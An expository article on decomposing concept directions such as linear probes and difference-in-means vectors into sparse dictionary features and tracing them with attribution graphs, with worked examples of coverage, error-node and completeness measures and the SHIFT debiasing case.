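# Decomposing a concept direction into sparse dictionary features for circuit tracing

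## Concept directions, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that corresponds to some property of a text, such as toxicity, sentiment or truth. Researchers use these vectors to detect the property or to push the model towards it. Circuit tracing follows one number that a model computes on one prompt back to the words it came from, usually through "features". These are the units of a second network that researchers train to represent the model's activations using only a few active units at a time. Combining the two techniques means finding which features produce a concept direction's signal on a given prompt, and how much of the signal they account for.

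Circuit tracing normally starts from the model's next token (a word or a piece of one), which makes concept directions hard to trace. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt in which a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the next sentence opens with "The platform". The model may well predict "removed", which is harmless, even though a classifier trained on the activations can detect the toxicity. A graph for "removed" contains only what made that token likely, so it may leave out the steps by which the model recognised the abuse. The paper calls this the "token bottleneck".

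### Directions that read and directions that write

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The vector, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's embedding and everything these blocks have added so far. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 dimensions and passes through 26 layers.

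A linear probe is a classifier trained on residual-stream vectors. To train one, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the vector $x$ at a chosen layer and token position for each, and fit a weight vector $w$ so that the dot product $w^\top x$ is high for texts with the concept and low for the rest. This dot product is the probe score. It is computed for a single prompt, whereas the probe's accuracy is computed over many.

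There is a quicker route to a concept direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the texts that have the concept, average those of the texts that lack it, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Researchers often use it as a steering vector $v$, adding it to the residual stream while the model runs so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$.

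The probe weights and the steering vector are not two estimates of the same thing, because the probe weights turn an activation into a number without changing the model's computation, while the steering vector is used to change the activation. The clearest account of the difference comes from neuroimaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter (the weights that extract a signal from the data) from a pattern (the way the signal shows up in the data). Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The heartbeat channel gets a weight of the same size as the other channel, even though it contains none of the signal.

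A second example of theirs has numbers that one can check by hand. Two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first channel differs between them, and both classes share the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which is $(1, 2)$. It puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first, even though the second is unrelated to the class. The gap between the class means stays at 3, but the standard deviation within each class falls from about 1.01 to about 0.65 because noise in the second channel cancels noise in the first. The correlation between score and class label rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern: $\Sigma\,(1,2)^\top = (0.42, 0)^\top$, which correctly points along the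 first channel only.

For a single probe the general relation is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w$$

where $w$ is the filter, $a$ the pattern and $\Sigma_x$ the covariance of the data. If the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, the two vectors point the same way. Correlations generally pull them apart.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carry this algebra over to language models. The direction that separates two classes best (under Gaussian assumptions) is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, with $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within classes, and multiplying it by the covariance of the activations gives back a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. So the difference in means is the pattern that belongs to the best probe. They then built a family of directions that runs from one to the other,

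$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where a small $\lambda$ gives something close to the best probe and a very large one gives $\Delta\mu$. They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared the steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was near the average within-class variance. At that setting, a random text with the concept outscored a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for $\Delta\mu$. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times larger. Steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of $\Delta\mu$ for truthfulness but worked about as well as $\Delta\mu$ for sentiment, so the practical harm from confusing the probing and steering directions depends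 a good deal on the concept.

Covariance aside, a difference in means measures how activations vary with a concept but doesn't account for what later layers do with that variation. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The difference in means separated the two groups perfectly. But adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, the opposite of the desired effect. The researchers also built a detecting direction and a refusal direction from the model's output vocabulary, and these were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.12). For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its JSON output in code fences, one vector both detected the behaviour and removed it.

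Galeone and colleagues also found that two directions that each separated real from invented entities almost perfectly had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with each other. A concept may not have a single direction, and a graph built from a direction is about the specific vector used to build it.

### Sparse dictionaries

A model's own units make poor building blocks for an explanation, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse dictionary is a network with one wide hidden layer that re-expresses activations through many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. The common kinds share one pair of equations, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set out in roughly this form:

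$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the input activation, $\hat{y}$ is the network's approximation of a target activation $y$, and $f$ is a function that sets most entries of $a$ to zero. (JumpReLU, a common choice, keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero.) Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one dictionary feature. The feature's encoder vector is its row of $W_{enc}$, and its dot product with $x$ determines how active the feature is. Its decoder vector is its column of $W_{dec}$, which the network scales by that activation and adds to the output. The encoder vector thus reads from an activation, as probe weights do, and the decoder vector writes to one, as a steering vector does.

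What separates the kinds of dictionary is the choice of $x$ and $y$. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) they are the same activation, so the network learns to rebuild its own input. In a transcoder, $x$ is the input of an MLP and $y$ is that MLP's output, so the network learns to imitate a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs on the loss

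$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|a\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate imitation. The second penalises total activation, which drives most features to zero on any given input. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between them. In practice, no setting makes both terms zero, so some reconstruction error always remains.

Transcoders have a clear advantage over SAEs for circuit tracing. An SAE feature before an MLP affects an SAE feature after it through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the effect depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces the MLP, and the connections from its features to later ones can be computed by multiplying vectors.

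A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea over depth. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of all layers up to $\ell$ write there:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

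They minimise the squared error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

in which $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ stands for all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. The tanh flattens out, so a feature that is already strongly active costs hardly anything more if it becomes stronger still. The point of the cross-layer design is economy. Models often keep a piece of information alive by amplifying it again in many successive layers; single-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition, and a CLT can cover them all with one.

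The drawback of CLTs is their size. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor, and that training one on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, with more features and more training text, would take about 3,800 hours. Single-layer transcoders remain a reasonable substitute. In a joint project of several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 and found CLTs generally better, but not dramatically so.

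### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the linear contributions that the parts of a model make to a target on one prompt. Nearly all current work follows the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which first replaces the MLP output at every layer $\ell$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. On its own, the resulting replacement model is a rough approximation of the original. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

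The next step corrects this for one prompt at a time by running the original model, recording the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token position, and adding these differences back as constants. Each difference becomes an error node, which represents what the dictionary failed to reconstruct there. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on this prompt, but this does not guarantee that the two models compute the outputs in the same way.

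Error nodes are recorded numbers that no feature explains. They have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they block the tracing of the important circuits.

Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear. An attention head computes how strongly each position attends to each earlier one (the attention pattern) and copies information between them accordingly, while normalisation divides by the size of the activation vector. The recipe fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. Copying through a head is then a linear map, and the input to every feature, before its threshold, is a linear function of earlier features, embeddings and errors.

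The edges then follow by multiplication. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times the linear weight between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Feature $s$ is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and feature $t$ is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The sum runs over the layers to which $s$ writes before $t$ reads. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ contains the derivatives of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream at the source. The triangle means that MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators are held constant. The Jacobian is a sum over paths whose steps either stay in the residual stream or pass through an attention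 head. Paths through an MLP are excluded because the dictionary features already represent them as separate nodes.

An edge from a source feature depends on how closely the feature's decoder vectors, carried forward through the fixed attention, align with the target's input direction. Multiplying that alignment by the source's activation gives the edge weight, so an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5 give a weight of 1. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces the scaled decoder vectors. Apart from any bias term, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold, so the graph decomposes that value rather than just ranking the important parts.

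*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how to compute every edge into a target with one backward pass. The target's encoder vector is inserted as a gradient at the place where the target reads. After the backward pass, each edge is the dot product of the gradient at an earlier node with what that node writes. Hanna and Ameisen expand at most the 7,500 most influential features, and a graph for the Qwen-3 models takes between a few seconds and a minute or two.

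A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The thresholds are admittedly arbitrary, chosen by hand to produce graphs that a person can read.

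In one of their examples, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which feed features that promote the right initial in the right place, and these feed a feature for producing "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. They guess that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which a method that holds attention fixed cannot show. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), an open library for training CLTs and building graphs from them, still holds the attention patterns fixed and lists attention as future work.

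### Where a direction enters the graph

In the standard graph, the target is a logit, the model's raw score for one possible next token. Its input vector is the token's unembedding vector (the direction in the final residual stream that raises that token's score) minus the average unembedding vector over all tokens. The usual target is therefore already the score of a direction. To trace a probe score instead, one replaces the target's encoder vector in the edge formula with the probe's weight vector, at the layer and position where the probe is applied, and leaves the rest of the construction unchanged. The documentation of the circuit-tracer library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a demonstration in which users specify directions as targets this way.

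When a concept direction is a target in an attribution graph, the graph shows which features write to it, and the distinction between filters and patterns starts to matter. In the two-channel example with weights $(1, 2)$, a feature that writes only to the second channel would have an edge to the score twice as large as a feature that writes equally strongly to the first, although the second channel carries no information about the class. The edge is correct because the feature does move the score, but it doesn't show that the feature represents the concept. Tracing $\Delta\mu$ avoids this problem, but the score being traced is then the projection onto $\Delta\mu$, which often detects the concept less well.

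A direction can also be the source in a graph, which then shows what the direction changes downstream. This use naturally suits steering vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such a graph, in which the source is a concept vector injected into a model and the target is the model's decision on whether it detects the injection. If $L_s$ is the target's value at steering strength $s$, the quantity to explain is $\Delta L = L_s - L_0$. The nodes are SAE features in the later layers, each sized by its contribution to $\Delta L$. A strong injection can switch features on and off, so derivatives at a single point would be misleading. The method instead integrates them along the path from strength zero to $s$.

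Researchers have taken four approaches to connecting a concept direction with the features that explain it. The most direct makes the probe score the target of the graph, which Palit and colleagues call Concept-Targeted Attribution. The second approximates the direction as a weighted sum of a few dictionary features (sparse approximation) and traces those features. Both use an existing dictionary that was trained without reference to the concept, so it may miss part of the direction, though researchers can measure how much. The third fits the direction and the dictionary to each other, for instance by restricting the direction to combinations of features from the outset. The fourth uses no sparse dictionary and traces the direction through the model's own components.

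## Three ways to measure what a dictionary misses

A dictionary can miss part of a concept direction in three ways. Its features may not add up to the vector. They may add up to most of the vector but lack the part that produces the score on a particular prompt. Or they may reproduce the vector well while the signal along it comes from upstream activity that no feature explains. Each problem has its own measure, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

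### Covering the direction and covering the score

Let $w$ be the concept direction and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ the decoder vectors of $k$ chosen dictionary features. (Several algorithms exist for choosing them.) The best approximation is the weighted sum that comes closest to $w$, and whatever remains is the residual $r$:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i, \qquad r = w - \hat{w}$$

The share of the direction covered is the fraction of the squared length of $w$ that the approximation reproduces:

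$$C_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

With the best coefficients, this equals the squared cosine between $w$ and $\hat{w}$. The squaring is easy to forget when a paper gives only the cosine. A cosine of 0.8 means the features cover 64% of the direction, and 0.5 means 25%.

The second measure depends on the prompt. The probe score is $w^\top x = \hat{w}^\top x + r^\top x$, so the share of the score covered is

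$$C_{\text{score}}(x) = \frac{\hat{w}^\top x}{w^\top x}$$

The share of a direction that a dictionary covers can differ greatly from the share of the score it supplies on a particular activation. In a three-dimensional example, the direction is $w = (0.64, -0.48, 0.60)$, which has length 1, and the dictionary has only two vectors, $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$. The best approximation is $(0.64, -0.48, 0)$, which covers 64% of the direction's squared length. For the activation $(5, 1, 0.5)$, the score is $3.20 - 0.48 + 0.30 = 3.02$, and the approximation supplies 2.72 of that, or 90%. The activation $(1, 1, 4)$ lies mostly along the axis that the dictionary lacks, so the approximation supplies only 0.16 of its score of 2.56, or 6%.

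The share of the score covered can also be negative or exceed 100%. With the activation $(5, 1, -2)$, the covered part is still 2.72, but the residual contributes $-1.20$ and the total falls to 1.52, so the share is 179%. When a score is close to zero, the covered part and the residual's contribution are more informative than the share.

The approximation can also exaggerate differences between prompts. The scores of the first two activations differ by only 0.46 (3.02 and 2.56), but their covered parts differ by 2.56. Someone who saw only the approximation would wrongly conclude that the probe separates these prompts sharply.

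Averaging over many prompts brings the two measures closer together only under a special condition. If the activations have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, the mean square of the covered part relative to that of the whole score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{w}^\top x)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x)^2\big]} = \frac{\hat{w}^\top \Sigma_x \hat{w}}{w^\top \Sigma_x w}$$

This ratio equals $C_{\text{dir}}$ if the activations vary equally in all directions and have no correlations. Changing the variances in the example changes the ratio but leaves the direction, the dictionary and the 64% the same. If the third axis has nine times the variance of the other two, the ratio is $0.64 / 3.88$, about 16%. If the first two axes each have nine times the variance of the third, it is 94%.

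### How much coverage chance gives

Dictionaries for language models are overcomplete, meaning they have many more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. A common size for Gemma 2 2B is 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. Such a dictionary normally spans the whole space, so any 2,304 linearly independent decoder vectors from it can reproduce any direction exactly, even a random one. A coverage figure therefore means little without $k$, the number of features used.

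It also needs a chance level. Suppose the dictionary consists of $M$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The dot product of one such vector with a fixed unit vector is close to a normal variable with variance $1/d$. The largest of $M$ independent standard normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the best-matching vector has a dot product of about $\sqrt{2\ln M / d}$ with the direction. Subtracting that component leaves a fraction $1 - 2\ln M/d$ of the squared length. Repeating the step $k$ times gives

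$$C_{\text{chance}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\ln M}{d}\right)^{k}$$

The step-by-step argument comes from data compression. Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012) used it in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* to analyse a code that approximates a signal with a few columns of a random matrix.

For $M = 16{,}384$ and $d = 2{,}304$, each step removes about 0.84% of what is left, and 50 features cover about 34% of a direction by chance. The table adds other values of $k$ and a larger dictionary.

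| Features used ($k$) | Chance level, $M = 16{,}384$ | Chance level, $M = 73{,}728$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 9% |
| 50 | 34% | 39% |
| 100 | 57% | 62% |
| 200 | 82% | 86% |

Making the dictionary 4.5 times larger hardly matters, because $M$ enters only through its logarithm. Doubling $k$ matters a great deal.

These figures are too high for small $k$. The code of Venkataramanan and colleagues uses a new set of $M$ columns at every step, whereas selection from a real dictionary reuses the same set, from which the best vectors have already been taken. The value $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ is also slightly too large for dictionaries of this size. The formula is still good enough to show that 30% coverage with 50 features is unimpressive. Running the same selection algorithm on a random dictionary with the same $M$ and $k$ would give a closer comparison.

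Uniformly random vectors may still be too easy a baseline to beat. Activations and the differences between class means both vary more in some directions than in others, so random vectors with the same covariance as the activations would probably match a concept direction better. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, initialized SAEs with both kinds of random vector and kept some component at or near its random values during training. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for fully trained ones, and scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts. If near-random dictionaries do that well on standard tests, a coverage figure alone is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

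Different sets of features can each fully cover the same direction. For example, two vectors of equal length that lean 80 degrees away from $w$ on opposite sides add up to a vector exactly along $w$, because their sideways parts cancel. Another pair can do the same while leaning at right angles to the first pair's lean. Each pair covers 100% of the direction, yet every vector in one pair has a cosine of only 0.03 with every vector in the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version of this for activations that lie along a single line. Infinitely many SAEs reconstruct these activations perfectly, and two such SAEs can have active decoder vectors that are arbitrarily close to perpendicular to each other.

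### Splitting the score by active features

The approximation $\hat{w}$ gives one way to divide a probe score among features:

$$w^\top x = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,(d_i^\top x) + r^\top x$$

The coefficients $c_i$ are the same on every prompt, and the encoder is not used. A feature can receive a share of the score even when it is inactive, since $d_i^\top x$ is rarely zero.

The alternative is to leave the direction alone and encode the activation. An SAE writes $x$ as a sum over active features, plus a decoder bias $b_{dec}$ and an error $e$. Taking the dot product with $w$ gives

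$$w^\top x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top b_{dec} + w^\top e$$

Each active feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the direction. The bias term is the same on every prompt, so it doesn't affect differences in score between prompts. The error term is the dot product of the SAE's reconstruction error with the direction.

If the dictionary vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the encoder projects onto them, the two sums agree feature by feature. In an overcomplete dictionary they can disagree completely. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w = (1, 0)$. The direction $w$ equals $d_1$, so feature 1 covers all of it. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$, which is $5 d_2$, and the encoder sets feature 2 to 5 and feature 1 to 0. The score is 3. The first sum assigns all of it to feature 1 and the second assigns all of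 it to feature 2 ($5 \times 0.6$), with no remainder in either.

The first answer shows what the probe measures in dictionary terms, while the second shows what was active when the probe gave its score. The second has the same form as the edges of an attribution graph, and it also works for any other vector that reads from the residual stream. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies it to a transcoder's encoder vectors to find which SAE features tend to activate each transcoder feature.

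Leaving out the activations changes the result in practice, because a feature can point along the probe direction and still hardly ever be active. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking features for a truth probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 16,384 features. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. One ranking used only the size of $w^\top d_i$. The other came from a sparse mask trained to reproduce the probe score from as few of the contributions $a_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ as possible. The two top-16 lists shared only 3 features. Removing the mask's 16 features from the activation changed the model's answer on 17.6% of statements, close to the 18.1% for removing the whole direction. Removing the 16 best-aligned features changed it on 6.1%.

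The ranking by alignment also depends heavily on how the probe was fitted. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different amounts of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). All of them reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data, but the most strongly regularised probe shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unregularised one. They used a different probe for their main experiments because its direction doesn't depend on a regularisation setting.

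The error term can be large even when the overall reconstruction is good. If an activation has length 100 and the SAE leaves 21% of its squared length unexplained, the average in that experiment, the error vector has length 46. A score of 5 on a unit-length probe reflects only a tiny part of the activation, so the error could contribute all of that score, none of it, or a large amount with the opposite sign.

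### Error nodes and the scores of a graph

The third measure concerns where the signal came from. In a graph with the probe score as its target $p$, the direct edges into $p$ add up to the score, apart from any bias. The error-node share is the part that arrives straight from error nodes:

$$E(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{error nodes } n} A_{n \to p}}{w^\top x}$$

If 2 of the 5 units along $d_1$ in the earlier activation $(5, 1, 0.5)$ came from an upstream error node, that node would contribute $2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$, or 42% of the score of 3.02. The dictionary would still cover 90% of the score, because covering means only that the signal lies along dictionary vectors, and an error node can also write along those vectors.

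The reverse happens if the 0.5 units along the third axis come from a word embedding. No dictionary vector covers the 0.30 they contribute to the score, but their origin is fully known. In this example, the uncovered part of the score and the part from error nodes don't overlap. For the activation $(1, 1, 4)$, the 4 units on the third axis could also come from embeddings. If features supplied the rest, the error-node share would be zero even though the dictionary covers only 6% of the score.

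Errors can also act indirectly, by raising a feature that raises the probe score. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that account for such paths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) defines both. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. Replacement is the fraction of end-to-end influence that runs from embeddings to the output entirely through features.

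Both scores were designed for logits, and adapting them to a probe takes one substitution. A standard graph usually has several output nodes. According to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the circuit-tracer library includes up to ten candidate tokens by default, aiming for 95% of the probability, and the influence calculation weights each by its probability. With a probe there is a single output node $p$ with weight 1. (A probe applied at several token positions would need a choice of weights.)

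Let $\bar{A}$ be the matrix of scaled edges used for pruning, with $\bar{A}_{n,m}$ the entry for the edge from $m$ to $n$, and let $B$ be the influence matrix computed from it. Write $q_p = 1$ for the target and $q_n = B_{p,n}$ for every feature $n$. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n q_n \big(1 - \sum_{\text{errors } m} \bar{A}_{n,m}\big)}{\sum_n q_n}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{\text{embeddings } m} B_{p,m}$$

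where $n$ runs over the target and the features. Leaving biases aside, every path traced back from the probe ends at either an embedding or an error node, so one minus replacement is the influence that starts from errors.

To continue the example, if feature 1 supplies the other 3 units along $d_1$ and feature 2 supplies the single unit along $d_2$, the edges into the probe are 1.92 from feature 1, $-0.48$ from feature 2, 0.30 from the embedding and 1.28 from the error node. Their absolute values sum to 3.98, so the scaled inputs are 0.48, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.32. If feature 1 gets half its input from embeddings and half from an earlier error node, while feature 2 depends only on embeddings, replacement is $0.08 + 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.44$. Completeness is the average of 0.68 for the probe, 0.5 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, weighted by 1, 0.48 and 0.12, which comes to 0.65.

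The error node thus provides 42% of the score but only 32% of the scaled input, because taking absolute values makes the $-0.48$ add to the total input instead of subtracting from it. The gap can be much wider. If two error nodes contribute $+2$ and $-2$, the error-node share is zero, although they would be large errors under both completeness and replacement.

Completeness gives partial credit, while replacement falls with every step at which an error enters. Ameisen and colleagues report that, on one example prompt, a CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Single-layer transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but 0.37 for replacement. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path from embedding to logit had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. If errors remove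 a fifth of the influence at each step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

Better reconstruction doesn't always raise these scores. Der and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a nested one, in which half of the features were also trained to reconstruct the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. The nested SAE reconstructed single tokens slightly less well (an error of 0.167 versus 0.162) but had higher completeness and replacement scores at every conversation length tested.

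The scores also depend on how much of the graph is kept. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, and pruning one of their acronym graphs from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version for simplified graphs, counting only features in a labelled group towards either score.

A probe's scores aren't directly comparable with a logit's on the same prompt. A probe at layer 12 of a 26-layer model has fewer layers before it than a logit does, so fewer layers can introduce errors and paths tend to be shorter. This alone may raise its replacement score. A random direction traced from the same layer and token position would be a fairer comparison.

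## Using the direction itself as the target of the graph

A probe score is a single number, like a logit, so circuit tracing can start from either. Starting from the probe score avoids having to decompose the direction into dictionary features first. The calculation uses the whole vector, including any part that no small set of features could reproduce, and the dictionary is needed only to explain where the signal came from. This idea predates current attribution graphs. In 2024, researchers traced a trained classifier back through sparse features to repair it.

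### Tracing a classifier with SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a classifier from relying on an unintended cue, without using labelled examples that separate that cue from the intended one. They used professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label it perfectly by detecting gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

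The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Its input was the residual stream at the end of the penultimate layer, averaged over a biography's tokens. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature and each SAE error as a node. For every node, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the classifier's loss. To do this, they multiplied the node's activation by the gradient of the loss, taken at ten steps between zero and the actual activation.

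The resulting circuit had 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". The researchers deleted the 55 features from the model's computation, a procedure they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

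| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the probe | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with labels. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 features most responsible for gender accuracy, and deleting them also gave 88.5% accuracy for profession, though accuracy for the worst group was lower (62.9%). Deleting 55 neurons picked with the same data gave only 75.5% accuracy for profession.

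Later papers have reused the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) draws the circuit of a Bias in Bios classifier with a general-purpose SAE and again with a fine-tuned one. CircuitLasso, a method from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), reaches about the same accuracy as SHIFT with fewer features and much less computing time.

SHIFT's circuit differs from an attribution graph in several ways. It describes a whole dataset, because Marks and colleagues sum each feature's effects over token positions and then average over examples. Its target is the classifier's loss, whereas a probe-targeted graph would target the score. The effects are estimated using gradients that pass through the model's nonlinear parts, so they don't add up exactly to the target. SAE errors can also receive edges in this circuit, while error nodes in an attribution graph have no inputs.

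### The direction in the edge formula

For a concept direction $w$ that reads the residual stream at layer $\ell_p$ and token position $c_p$, the edge formula changes in only one place, with $w$ standing where the target's encoder vector was:

$$A_{s \to p} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_p} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_p,\ell_p}\; w$$

The other symbols mean the same as for an edge between two features.

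A probe, unlike a feature, has no threshold, so the edges into it add up to the score itself:

$$w^\top x = \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s \to p} + \sum_{\text{embeddings}} A_{s \to p} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s \to p} + \beta$$

where $\beta$ collects the contributions of bias terms.

The best argument for using the direction as the target is that the sum is exact for any $w$, whether or not $w$ resembles anything in the dictionary. If researchers first replaced $w$ with a few features, they would lose the part of the score that comes from the residual, which could be most of the score on some prompts. With $w$ itself as the target, gaps in the dictionary appear as edges from error nodes, and the score being explained doesn't change.

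The formula also works for probes that average over tokens, like the one Marks and colleagues used. Averaging is linear, so if the text has $T$ tokens, one inserts $w/T$ at each position and adds up the edges.

Only nodes in layers before the point where the probe reads, at the same or an earlier token position, can have an edge into $p$. A logit graph extends to the end of the model, so it can contain many features that cannot affect the probe score.

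### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues applied the method to four concepts in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using existing cross-layer transcoders. For each concept they took 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts of at most 60 tokens and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The traced direction was the difference between the class means, scaled to length 1.

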